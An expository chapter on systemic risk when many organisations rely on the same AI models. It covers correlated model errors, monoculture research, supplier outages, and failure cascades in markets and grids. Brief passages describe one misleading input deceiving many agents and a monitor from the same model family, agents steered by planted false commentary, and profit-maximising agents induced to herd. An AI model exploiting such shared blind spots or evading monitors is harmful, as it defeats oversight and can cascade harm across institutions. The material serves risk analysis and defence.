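If AI agents at forty banks make the same mistake on the same morning, a clerk who catches it at one bank protects only that bank, and staff at the other thirty-nine have to catch it too. An agent's authority limits the harm it can do to its own organisation, but when many agents fail at the same time, more organisations need help at once and fewer can give it.

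### How engineers estimate shared failures

Engineers who design safety equipment have the same problem on a smaller scale. A chemical plant may have three pressure sensors so that it can survive the loss of one, but the spares are useless if a technician miscalibrated all three. The usual way to allow for this is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits each component's failure rate, λ, into failures with their own causes and failures from a cause that hits the whole group. The share with a common cause is β:

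λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The same calculation applies to organisations. The earlier example of a hundred banks compared fully independent failures with fully shared ones, and the beta-factor model covers the cases in between. Suppose 100 institutions each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given week. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more institutions fail in the same week is about 1 in 13 million, or roughly once in 250,000 years.

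If β is 10%, each institution still has about a 1% chance of failing each week, but a tenth of that chance comes from a cause they all share. All 100 fail together about once every 1,000 weeks, or 19 years. The average is still about one failure a week, so a regulator who only counted incidents could go many years without noticing any difference.

*Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, gives typical values of β for safety equipment. Some come from the international standard IEC 61508, and one comes from a 1987 checklist by Humphreys. The last column applies each value to the 100 institutions.

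| β | Where the value comes from | How often all 100 would fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Lowest value in IEC 61508 for the controllers that process sensor readings | Once in about 380 years |
| 5% | Highest value in IEC 61508 for those controllers | Once in 38 years |
| 10% | Highest value in IEC 61508 for sensors and for devices such as valves | Once in 19 years |
| 30% | Worst possible score on Humphreys's checklist | Once in 6 years |

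These values describe equipment whose designers tried to keep the backups from failing together. Banks and utilities don't choose their AI models with each other's safety in mind, so their β could be higher, but nobody has measured it.

The model also makes the crude assumption that a common cause brings down everything in the group. A flaw in an AI model might stop only half the institutions that use it, because the others set tighter limits. Suppose a shared fault appears once in 250 weeks and gives each institution a 50% chance of failing. Any two of them would still fail together from a shared cause once in 1,000 weeks, as before. But about fifty institutions would fail at once every five years, instead of a hundred every nineteen. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) compares several failure models that give the same results for every pair of components and differ only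 for larger groups. Most studies of AI compare models two at a time, so even a precise result wouldn't show how many institutions would fail at once.

Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the "coupling factor", the common feature that exposes all the components to that cause. A shared AI model is a coupling factor. It can expose all its users at once to a sudden change, such as a bad update or an outage. It can also have a blind spot, a type of case that it tends to get wrong. A blind spot causes simultaneous failures only if many users encounter such cases at the same time, as when a new law introduces the same unfamiliar form at every benefits office in the same week. Experiments on AI models mostly measure blind spots, while outages at suppliers are better evidence about sudden changes.

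### Research on monoculture

The research began with hiring, where many employers may screen applicants with the same software. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing a more accurate algorithm can leave everyone worse off, even if the algorithm never breaks down.

In their argument, two companies each have one vacancy and choose from the same applicants. If each company ranks the applicants independently, the one that hires second often gets its first choice, because the other company preferred somebody else. If both use the same algorithm, the second company always gets the algorithm's second choice. This loss can outweigh the benefit of the algorithm's greater accuracy, so that the two companies together make worse hires. Yet each company may do better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, in which case neither has a reason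 to stop.

Banks that each choose the most accurate model could be in a similar position, but the loss in the hiring model is a somewhat weaker workforce, which is far less serious than a failed payment system. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. However, the proof doesn't cover services that stop working.

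The worry for a person being assessed is that every system will reject them. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) tested whether systems that share components reject the same people. Sharing training data reliably made this worse. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed results that depended heavily on how developers adapted it. In the invented case, two benefits offices using the same foundation model could therefore turn down quite different claimants.

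*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) found that commercial systems already in use tended to fail the same people. Improving individual systems mostly didn't change this. If one bank wrongly freezes a person's account, they can normally open one at another bank, so the same number of mistakes does more harm when every bank makes them about the same person than when they are spread across many people.

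### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of several hundred language models. They used the answers that 349 models gave to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and that 71 models gave to about 14,000 questions on another, Helm. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions.

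On the Helm leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would have given 33%. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

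One pair of models on Helm, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public information linking the two models. A regulator would have listed them as separate suppliers.

The 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It is not an estimate of β, which depends on how often they are wrong together. For many decisions in infrastructure, there is only one way to be wrong. If two banks' agents each hold a valid payment, they have made the same mistake by definition, and what matters is whether they hold the same payments or make the mistake in the same week.

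In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, each of 20 employers picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers' choices had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so not all of these rejections were errors. In a second simulation, each employer hired one person. Sharing a single model helped the applicants who found work, because several employers wanted the same people, who could then choose the job they liked best.

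Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make the most serious objection to these results in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Garg also worked on the 2025 study, and Raghavan on the 2021 one. They point out that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose two models each get 5% of easy questions and 35% of hard ones wrong, and half the questions are hard. Each is wrong 20% of the time, so if their errors were independent overall, both would be wrong on 4% of questions. The actual figure would be about 6%, even if their errors were unrelated among questions of the same difficulty.

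When Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, most of the correlation in the leaderboard data disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. But they had to infer each question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong, so a blind spot shared by every model would be counted as a hard question. In a second experiment, they found almost no excess correlation when they looked only at OpenAI's models, but it appeared once they added other companies' models for comparison. They conclude that monoculture is hardest to measure where it is most complete, and that they can't yet tell whether question difficulty or shared blind spots explain the leaderboard results.

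The reason the systems fail together affects what a bank should do about it, though it makes little difference on the day to the customers of forty banks, whose payments are stuck either way. If the models share a blind spot from their training, a bank could protect itself by using a different kind of system as the backup. If the cases are hard for any system, the bank needs to send them to a person with enough time to look into them. The reason also affects whether the risk is distinctive, because some cases are hard for older software and human staff too.

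### Tests on agents

Work published in 2026 has begun to test models that act, though mostly in simulations. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which ten agents bet on the answers to questions. The correlation between the agents' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, was 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for models from four different families.

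If two agents each had an error rate of 30%, roughly that of the main model in the study, and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 9% of questions. That share rises to about 17% with a correlation of 0.40, as for agents built on different models, and to about 23% with 0.68, as for agents built on the same model. Using different models therefore removes less than half of the increase above 9%.

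A related formula shows how little a bank gains if it has several agents check the same decision. N agents whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents, and ten agents on different models to about 2.2. Increasing the number of copies to forty made almost no difference. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the beta-factor model to AI systems that audit other AI systems and reaches the similar conclusion that faults hidden by a shared component will escape any number of auditors that share it. The paper cites earlier research in which nine AI judges from seven model families gave the equivalent of about two independent votes. By the same formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.44, close to what Begin and colleagues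 found for different models.

Begin and colleagues trace much of the similarity to a stage of training in which a model learns to favour the answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Developers commonly use this kind of training, so it could make different suppliers' models more alike. But the study used fairly small open models and two-choice questions about popular misconceptions, the kind of mistake that models with similar training data would share.

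In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), Ross, So and colleagues tested more recent models as traders. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and compared the part of each model's trading that the gap between price and true value didn't explain. This part was more alike in pairs of more capable models. Coming from the same company made no clear difference, but with only 21 pairs, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Kim and colleagues found. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also describes the number of providers as a weak guide to whether models fail independently.

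Ross and colleagues then put the models into a simulated market. When the agents had accurate information, their similarity helped, and the price stayed closer to the true value the more of them there were. The researchers then gave every agent the same false commentary, which put the true value 25–30% below the displayed figure. When only AI agents were trading, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that in a market of random traders.

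This is a good example of how a shared model and a shared source can combine. Each agent behaved reasonably given what it had read, and adding more agents only repeated the mistake. But the commentary told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the test partly measured whether they would follow instructions. The test also compared the agents with traders who bought and sold at random. Human traders or rule-based programs given the same false commentary might have done badly too.

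A small study by Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), *More Agents, More Reliable?*, points the other way. It had agents on three different models read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals, ten times each, and took a majority vote. On the seven chemicals with more than one hazard statement, the best model made no mistakes, the middle one failed on 7 of 69 runs and the weakest on 30 of 70. If the two weaker models' errors had been independent, they would have outvoted the best model about three times, but the vote failed only once. All the middle model's errors were on a single chemical, so the low overlap may be luck, but it shows that different models can fail on different cases. The vote still wasn't clearly better than using the best model alone.

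Joint failures don't necessarily become more frequent when models' errors become more similar, because better models also make fewer errors. Suppose better models cut each institution's weekly chance of failure from 1% to 0.1%, while β, the share of failures that hit all 100 institutions at once, rises from 10% to 50%. All 100 would then fail together once in 2,000 weeks instead of once in 1,000. The improvement would disappear if organisations responded by giving the agents more authority and removing fallbacks, since each joint failure would then do more damage.

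### Outages at shared suppliers

Nobody has yet reported an AI model update that stopped many essential services at once. The closest evidence comes from suppliers of ordinary software.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash and fail to restart. NPR's *Widespread technology outage disrupts flights and banking around the world* (2024) describes grounded flights at three large US airlines and disruption at the London Stock Exchange, hospitals in England and emergency phone lines in Alaska. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. The harm was widespread because CrowdStrike's customers included many large organisations that other people depend on. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft,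 at $5.4 billion.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't fix the machines that had already crashed. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time, and it took about six days to get 97% of them running again.

The Amazon cloud failure of 20 October 2025 began in conventional automation, when two programs that maintained the internet address of a database service in Virginia interfered with each other and left the address blank. The software couldn't correct this itself, so engineers had to. They restored the address in about three hours, but full recovery took about fifteen because other Amazon services relied on the database. Snapchat, the payment app Venmo, Lloyds Bank and Britain's tax authority were among the many services affected. CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, estimated the insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million.

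Both failures support the view that dependence on one supplier can disable many organisations at once, however careful each one is. They also show that this can happen without AI. A supplier of AI models is another possible point of failure, and its failures may be harder to notice, since a model can assess payments incorrectly without crashing.

### The outages of November 2026

Failures that happen close together don't always share a cause. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, a run of large outages in the United States led to speculation about a coordinated attack. Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages* and NDTV Profit's *Six Days, Four Major Outages* reported the causes below.

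| Date | Organisation | What stopped or slowed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–14 November | Microsoft | Email and other office services worldwide, for about a day or more | An old software bug, together with rerouted traffic and reduced server capacity |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | All US departures, for more than four hours | A new router that flooded an ageing network |
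| 13–14 November | Workday | Payroll and personnel systems | A disaster-recovery test that connected to live databases |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Transfers and payments | A software bug in the bank's own hardware |
| 17 November | Apple | iCloud, Apple Pay and the App Store | An internal update |

The aviation fault affected 17 of the country's 22 major air traffic control centres, according to Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks*. But UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026) reports that Microsoft found no sign of an attack or of AI involvement in its own outage, and denied any connection with the FAA's.

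Chance can produce a week like this more easily than it seems. If a country averages one large outage a week, at random times, a week with four or more will come about once a year. If it averages one a month, such a week will come about once in 200 years. Whether the coincidence looks suspicious therefore depends on how big an outage has to be to count, and only an investigation of each failure can settle whether they were connected.

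The outages did have some smaller links. Other banks' customers had trouble only when they dealt with Chase, according to NDTV Profit, so what looked like failures at several banks was mostly a failure at Chase. The Microsoft outage also broke the connectors that OpenAI's and Anthropic's services use to reach customers' data, according to Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026). An organisation that had bought agents from both companies to avoid depending on either could still have lost both to the same fault at Microsoft.

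### Why users of one model might not fail together

Two organisations with the same model will usually give it different instructions, data and permissions. The evidence suggests that such differences make their systems only somewhat less likely to fail together. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of a model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Firms can go further by building their own models. Some participants at a 2025 workshop, reported in *FIFAI II* by Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, expected Canadian firms' in-house trading models to reduce herding.

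Copies of the same model can also behave differently by chance. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) finds that a model given the same task under identical conditions may succeed on one run and fail on the next. But this variation protects individual customers more than it protects the system. Suppose forty banks use the same model, and an update raises its chance of wrongly holding a payment from 1% to 30%. The banks would hold different payments, so a customer whose payment is held at one bank might be able to pay through another, but every bank would wrongly hold about 30% of its payments.

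Limits on what an agent may do, such as a daily cap, are more dependable than differences in wording. They also help against malicious inputs. An attacker who finds an input that misleads one agent may be able to use it on others with the same model, causing many failures at once. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that the same input may also deceive a monitoring system from the same model family, so the limits need to be in ordinary software that doesn't consult the model.

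Another reply is that people also make the same mistakes as each other. Knight and Leveson compared 27 versions of a program that different people had written independently from one specification. Ghanem and Al-Bander recount that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. Toups and colleagues likewise found that dermatologists' errors partly predicted which cases AI systems would get wrong.

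This is a strong objection to the idea that correlated error is new, but it doesn't show that the amount of correlation is the same. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compared people and language models in simple games of choice. When players had no reason to agree or disagree, the models' choices were much more alike than people's. When players did better by choosing differently from each other, people were far better at it than the models. That ability could matter in a crisis, when it helps if forty banks don't all turn to the same backup. However, the games didn't test operational decisions, and no one has yet compared the models with experienced payment staff or benefits officers.

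The last reply is that a shared flaw needs only one repair. Forty banks with forty different systems must each find and fix their own faults, and the smaller banks may do it slowly or badly. A single supplier can afford better engineers and can correct a fault for everyone in an afternoon. Amazon's customers, for example, mostly just had to wait for Amazon's repair. But CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in little more than an hour, and recovery still took days because the damage was on customers' machines. A flawed model that had wrongly held payments or suspended claims would be more like the CrowdStrike case, since correcting the model wouldn't automatically release the payments or restore the claims.

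Suppliers can also keep a bad update from reaching everyone at once by releasing it in stages. If a supplier gives a new version to one of the 100 institutions on Monday, to ten on Wednesday and to the rest a week later, a flaw that appears within a day will stop one institution instead of a hundred. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases after its outage. Staged releases would help less with a blind spot that every version of the model has had from the start, or with a flaw that appears only at the end of the month, when all 100 institutions run their payrolls.

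## Whether failures spread between automated systems

Releasing an update in stages limits how many institutions fail initially, but not the harm those failures do to others. A bank that stops paying wages leaves its customers unable to pay rent and electricity bills, and other organisations' agents may react to the missing money in ways that cut off more people. Whether the failures multiply or die out depends largely on the average number of further failures that each one causes, called R as in epidemiology.

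### Counting further failures

If one failure causes R others on average, and each of those causes R more, the expected total, including the first, is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

This holds only if R is below 1. The expected total is 2 failures at R = 0.5, 5 at R = 0.8 and 20 at R = 0.95. Small changes in R therefore matter most when R is close to 1. Cutting R from 0.95 to 0.9 reduces the expected total from 20 to 10, while cutting it from 0.5 to 0.45 reduces the total only from 2 to about 1.8.

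If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and a failure may spread across the whole system. The cascade may also die out early, because the first few failures can happen to cause no others. If R is 1.2 and the number of further failures varies at random around that average, about 69% of cascades die out on their own. Three in a row would die out about a third of the time, so a short run of contained failures is weak evidence that R is below 1. Ten in a row would be much better evidence, because all ten would die out only about 2% of the time.

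A shared flaw multiplies the expected number of failures because it can stop many organisations at once. If each failure causes 0.8 further failures on average (R = 0.8), a bad update that stops forty banks leads to an expected total of 200 failures, compared with 5 if it stops only one bank. This assumes there are at least 200 organisations that could fail.

R is roughly the number of organisations that depend on a failed one, multiplied by the chance that each of them fails as a result. Eight dependents with a 10% chance each give an R of 0.8. R is an average across very different organisations. A company that clears payments for fifty banks might bring down dozens of others, while a small lender brings down none. During a crisis, R rises as failures use up repair crews and backup capacity, and falls once people start to intervene.

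### Networks that depend on each other

Some infrastructures depend on each other. Power stations need a communication network to control them, and the communication network needs electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) used a simple mathematical model to work out the effects of this mutual dependence in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, published in *Nature* in 2010.

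The model has two networks of equal size, one of power stations and one of computers, with random links inside each. Each station is paired with one computer, and each depends on the other. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. If a storm destroys some of the stations, their partner computers fail too. Those losses cut other computers off from their network, so those computers and their partner stations also fail, and the process repeats.

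The table gives results from the paper's equations for networks whose nodes (stations or computers) have four links on average.

| Share of nodes destroyed at the start | Still working in a single network | Still working in each of two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 40% | 53% | None |
| 75% | None | None |

At low levels of damage, mutual dependence between two networks makes little difference. But somewhere between 35% and 40% damage, the pair goes from nearly half working to not working at all, while a single network with the same damage would still be about half intact. Two dependent networks also need more links to hold together, about 2.46 per node compared with 1 for a single network.

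Slightly more damage is enough to cause the collapse, but the collapse may not be quick. With 40% destroyed, the share still working falls from 60% to 53%, then 43%, 39% and 36%, and keeps falling in smaller steps for a while. Engineers have time to act if each step takes a day, but not if it takes a fraction of a second.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that highly connected hubs, which make a single network more robust to random failures, give less protection when networks depend on each other. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. For example, a bank that serves millions of people could rely on one obscure identity-checking service.

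Actual power grids differ from the model in ways that mostly make it too pessimistic. The model has no batteries, no diesel generators and no staff who can run a power station by hand after losing contact with the control room. Every node depends completely on exactly one other node. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field, cites later work finding that reinforced nodes can prevent the catastrophic collapse.

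The model could also be too optimistic. A grid can fail while nearly all of it is still connected, because when a line fails, its power shifts to other lines and may overload them. Yang, Nishikawa and Motter modelled the North American grid in *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids* (2017) and found that the components vulnerable to cascades were a small but central part of the network. An engineer can't identify those components from the average number of links. The theory gives a good reason to look for mutual dependence between AI services and the grid that powers them, but we can't use it to judge how close any country is to a collapse.

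### The flash crash of 2010

The best-documented cascade between autonomous systems took place in the US stock market on 6 May 2010. The software followed fixed rules and included no AI agents in the modern sense. The two US market regulators investigated jointly and published their account in the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. Much of the cascade happened in trading of the E-mini, a futures contract that lets investors bet on or insure against changes in the S&P 500 share index.

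| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before 2:32 pm | Share indices are already falling on an unusually nervous day |
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund group's program starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 pm | High-frequency traders and others buy many of the contracts, and some sell shares at the same time, which spreads the fall to the share market |
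| About 2:45 pm | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but end up only about 200 contracts ahead |
| 2:45:28 pm | Buy orders are down to less than 1% of their level that morning, and the exchange automatically pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 pm | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
| 3:08 pm | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the fall |

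The mutual fund's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In a normal market, high volume means many people want to trade, so tying sales to volume is a sensible way to avoid swamping them. It was dangerous that afternoon because much of the volume came from fast traders passing the same contracts back and forth. The program responded to this volume as if it were demand and sold faster.

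The feedback can be written as a kind of reproduction number, R. If each contract the program sold changed hands about eleven times in the next minute, those trades alone would prompt it to sell about one more (9% of eleven), so R would be about 1. The feedback would fade with fewer trades per contract and grow with more.

During the five-second pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new starting price. The pause broke the loop in which falling prices triggered more selling, and it gave buyers a moment to return. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the mutual fund's program went on selling until 2:51, after prices had started to rise. The market therefore recovered without anyone having to stop the program that started the trouble.

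But the pause covered only the E-mini, and the failure had already spread to the market for individual shares. Many shares kept falling, partly because small investors had left standing instructions to sell if the price dropped. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before, covering more than 15,000 accounts. It found that the sixteen most active high-frequency traders behaved much the same during the crash as before it, although high-frequency traders got much of the blame. These sixteen never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts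 they had bought earlier, while the price fell further.

The 2010 Flash Crash resembles Perrow's idea of a normal accident in one respect, because most of the programs did what they usually did. But it was also partly a governance failure, because the mutual fund could easily have set its program to stop if the price fell too far. Researchers also disagree about how much that program mattered. Kirilenko and colleagues mention a market-data company, Nanex, which argued that the fund only placed orders that waited for a buyer, and a later study that found about half of the fund's orders did so.

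The crash supports both sides of the argument about AI. A failure spread between firms and markets faster than any person could have followed, but most prices were back to normal within about half an hour.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Two years later, an error at one firm, Knight Capital, produced a much larger volume of mistaken orders but didn't set off a similar cascade. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight installed new software on its order-routing servers at the end of July 2012, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused an old switch that had once activated it, so when customers' orders arrived on 1 August with the switch on, the old program started running.

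The old program was supposed to stop once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted completed shares and had not retested the program. The server therefore kept buying and selling after orders were filled. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million. Within a year it had merged with another firm.

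Knight had installed the new software on its servers in stages over several days, but this precaution didn't expose the fault, which stayed dormant until the first orders of the new kind arrived. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the old program before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop trading, and the positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit. Staff then made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old program on those too.

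This was a severe governance failure that harmed other investors, but the market as a whole kept working. In 37 of the 154 affected shares, prices moved by more than 10% while Knight's orders made up over half the trading, so some investors paid too much and others got a bargain.

Knight's failure didn't cascade partly because other firms could profit from its trades. A trader who sold to Knight at an inflated price made money and had no need to sell anything else in a hurry. Knight's own capital, and then its investors' money, absorbed the loss. In the flash crash, by contrast, the traders who bought from the mutual fund soon wanted to sell what they had bought, so each purchase led to another sale.

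The two cases suggest that the size of the first failure is a poor guide to how far it will spread. If a benefits office's AI agent wrongly suspends 10,000 claims, the number of other organisations that fail may depend less on the number of claims than on whether the landlords, banks and utilities that go unpaid then miss their own payments.

### Data centres in Virginia

In a more recent example from a power grid, a device that protects against lightning failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, an area with many data centres, at about 7 pm on 10 July 2024. The line's protection system correctly cut the power. It then switched the line back on several times, as such systems commonly do because many faults are brief. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit, and the voltage nearby dipped six times in 82 seconds.

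Each voltage dip lasted less than a tenth of a second. Data centres have batteries to cover such dips and usually return to the grid once the voltage recovers. But the *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found that some data centres also counted the dips. Three within a minute typically triggered a switch to backup power until someone manually switched the building back. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and didn't return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

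Losing demand can be as dangerous to a grid as losing supply, because generators briefly produce more power than is being used. In the incident NERC describes, frequency and voltage rose, though not to dangerous levels, and operators lowered the voltage by switching off equipment that had been supporting it. Going by the times NERC gives, a data centre set to react after five voltage dips in a minute would not have reached that count. The problem came from combining two protective systems that nobody had designed to work together.

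The same thing happened on a larger scale on 22 July 2026, and it could be felt from Washington to Chicago, according to *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026). PJM, which runs the grid, reported that data centres using 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power after a mechanical failure on a line. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group, using 1,099 megawatts, to disconnect as well. PJM's preliminary estimate of the total was about 3,800 megawatts, somewhat less than the sum of the two groups and nearly 4% of demand on its grid at the time.

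The first wave had a common cause, since the same voltage dip reached many data centres at once. The second was a cascade, because the first wave caused the high voltage that triggered it. Each megawatt lost in the first wave led to the loss of about 0.37 megawatts in the second. If that ratio had continued, a third wave of about 400 megawatts would have followed, but PJM reported none. Its operators brought the grid back within its limits in nine minutes, and the standards allow thirty.

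Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, by Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that "no individual setting was wrong". Switching to a battery costs a data centre almost nothing, while a shutdown of its computers is very expensive, so cautious settings make sense for each building. Companies copied the same designs from site to site as the industry grew. The switch to batteries counted as a success inside each data centre, so its own records showed no problem.

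The event also suggests that fallbacks do not always make a system safer. Switching to backup power protected the data centres but passed the disturbance on to everyone else. The companies in the fictional 2028 cascade do much the same when they move their work to other cloud firms.

These events did not require AI agents, even though many data centres now run AI. They are strong evidence that fixed rules in separate organisations can already interact in ways that surprise the people who wrote them, and claims about agents need testing against that baseline. They also show that regulation may be slow to catch up. Two years after the first event, data centres were still not subject to NERC's reliability standards. On 16 July 2026, six days before the second event, the US energy regulator ordered NERC to draft the first such standards by the end of the year. Requirements to stay connected during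 brief disturbances are not expected until 2027, though Texas brought in its own in August 2026.

Grid engineers have solved a similar problem before. PJM points out that wind and solar equipment used to disconnect too readily during minor faults, until they agreed on better settings. Once people have seen this kind of interaction, they can often reduce R by changing a setting.

### Experiments with AI agents

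Most experiments on whether AI agents spread failures use simulated markets. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Alejandro Lopez-Lira (2025) simulated a stock market in which language models traded with one another. Some were instructed to trade as value investors, who buy when a price looks low, and others as momentum traders, who buy when a price has been rising. The models mostly followed their instructions. Prices in the market were sometimes sensible, but bubbles sometimes formed.

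This suggests that R depends partly on the mix of instructions. When a momentum trader buys, the price rises, which gives other momentum traders a reason to buy. A value investor would sell to them and slow the rise. If enough customers asked their agents to follow trends, a market could become less stable without any change in the underlying model.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), a study for the US Federal Reserve by Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, examines herding, in which traders copy others instead of relying on their own information. Hansen and Lee had language models play a type of laboratory game that people had already played. Each trader gets a private hint about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did.

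Herding can turn a small mistake into a large one. If each hint is right 70% of the time and everyone copies the first two traders when those two agree, there is a 9% chance that both are wrong and everyone else is wrong too. If the traders all used their own hints, about 30% of them would usually be wrong, but all the traders in a large group would be extremely unlikely to be wrong at once.

In Hansen and Lee's experiments, the AI agents relied more on their private hints than people had, and herded less. On this evidence, replacing people with agents might lower R in a panic. But when Hansen and Lee told the agents to maximise profit, as a bank would probably tell its trading agent to do, the agents could be induced to herd when herding was the best strategy.

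This is compatible with the simulated market of Ross and colleagues, in which agents pushed prices far from their true value because they all read the same false commentary, not because they copied one another. AI agents could be less likely than people to spread a mistake but more likely to start out with the same one. A regulator who tested only for herding would miss these shared mistakes.

The beer game is a standard supply chain experiment in which players act as a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each player sees only the orders they receive and decides how much to order. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), John Sterman found that teams' costs were about ten times as high as necessary, mainly because players overreacted to small changes in demand and forgot about goods already on the way.

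An ordering error can grow at each step of a supply chain. Suppose shoppers want 10 more crates a week than usual. The shop orders 20 extra, half to meet the new demand and half to rebuild its stock. If the wholesaler and the distributor follow the same rule, the wholesaler orders 40 extra and the distributor 80, so the factory receives orders for eight times the true increase. An AI agent that tracked deliveries and could see the shop's sales would have no reason to over-order like this. Agents that saw only incoming orders and were instructed never to run out could over-order faster than people, and across thousands of products.

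Researchers can use toy settings like these to show that a mechanism is possible and which conditions make it stronger or weaker. They can also compare agents with people under the same rules, which real infrastructure rarely allows. But they can't use these settings to estimate a realistic R, because in most of them traders don't go bankrupt, managers don't phone rival firms to ask what is happening, and agents don't have the permissions they would have in a bank.

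The smart-grid blackout in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* is even weaker evidence than the Virginia events because it is a hypothetical scenario. Anyone can use the megawatts and times measured in Virginia to estimate how much the first wave added to the second. The scenario has no such measurements, so we can't use it to determine whether a disturbance among grid agents would grow or fade.

### When agents would raise or lower R

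AI agents could raise R by adding connections, even if nobody makes worse decisions. If an organisation with eight dependents gains four more because agents elsewhere start using its services, and each still has a 10% chance of failing with it, R rises from 0.8 to 1.2. The expected total is five failures when R is 0.8, but at 1.2 the whole system could fail.

Speed can also raise R, because a failure is more likely to reach a dependent organisation before anyone steps in. Goals that reward an agent for protecting its owner at others' expense, as the data centres' settings did, can raise it too. An agent that moves a company's cash out of a troubled bank within seconds may serve that company well, but if a thousand companies' agents do the same, the bank fails.

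On the other hand, an agent can take account of circumstances that a fixed rule ignores. In the invented case, the utility disconnects households that miss their bills after the bank stops paying wages. A rule-based program would disconnect everyone who was thirty days late. A well-designed agent might notice that thousands of customers of the same bank had missed a payment on the same day, and wait until a person had investigated. If agents halved the chance that each dependent organisation fails, R would be 0.6 even with twelve dependents, below the original 0.8.

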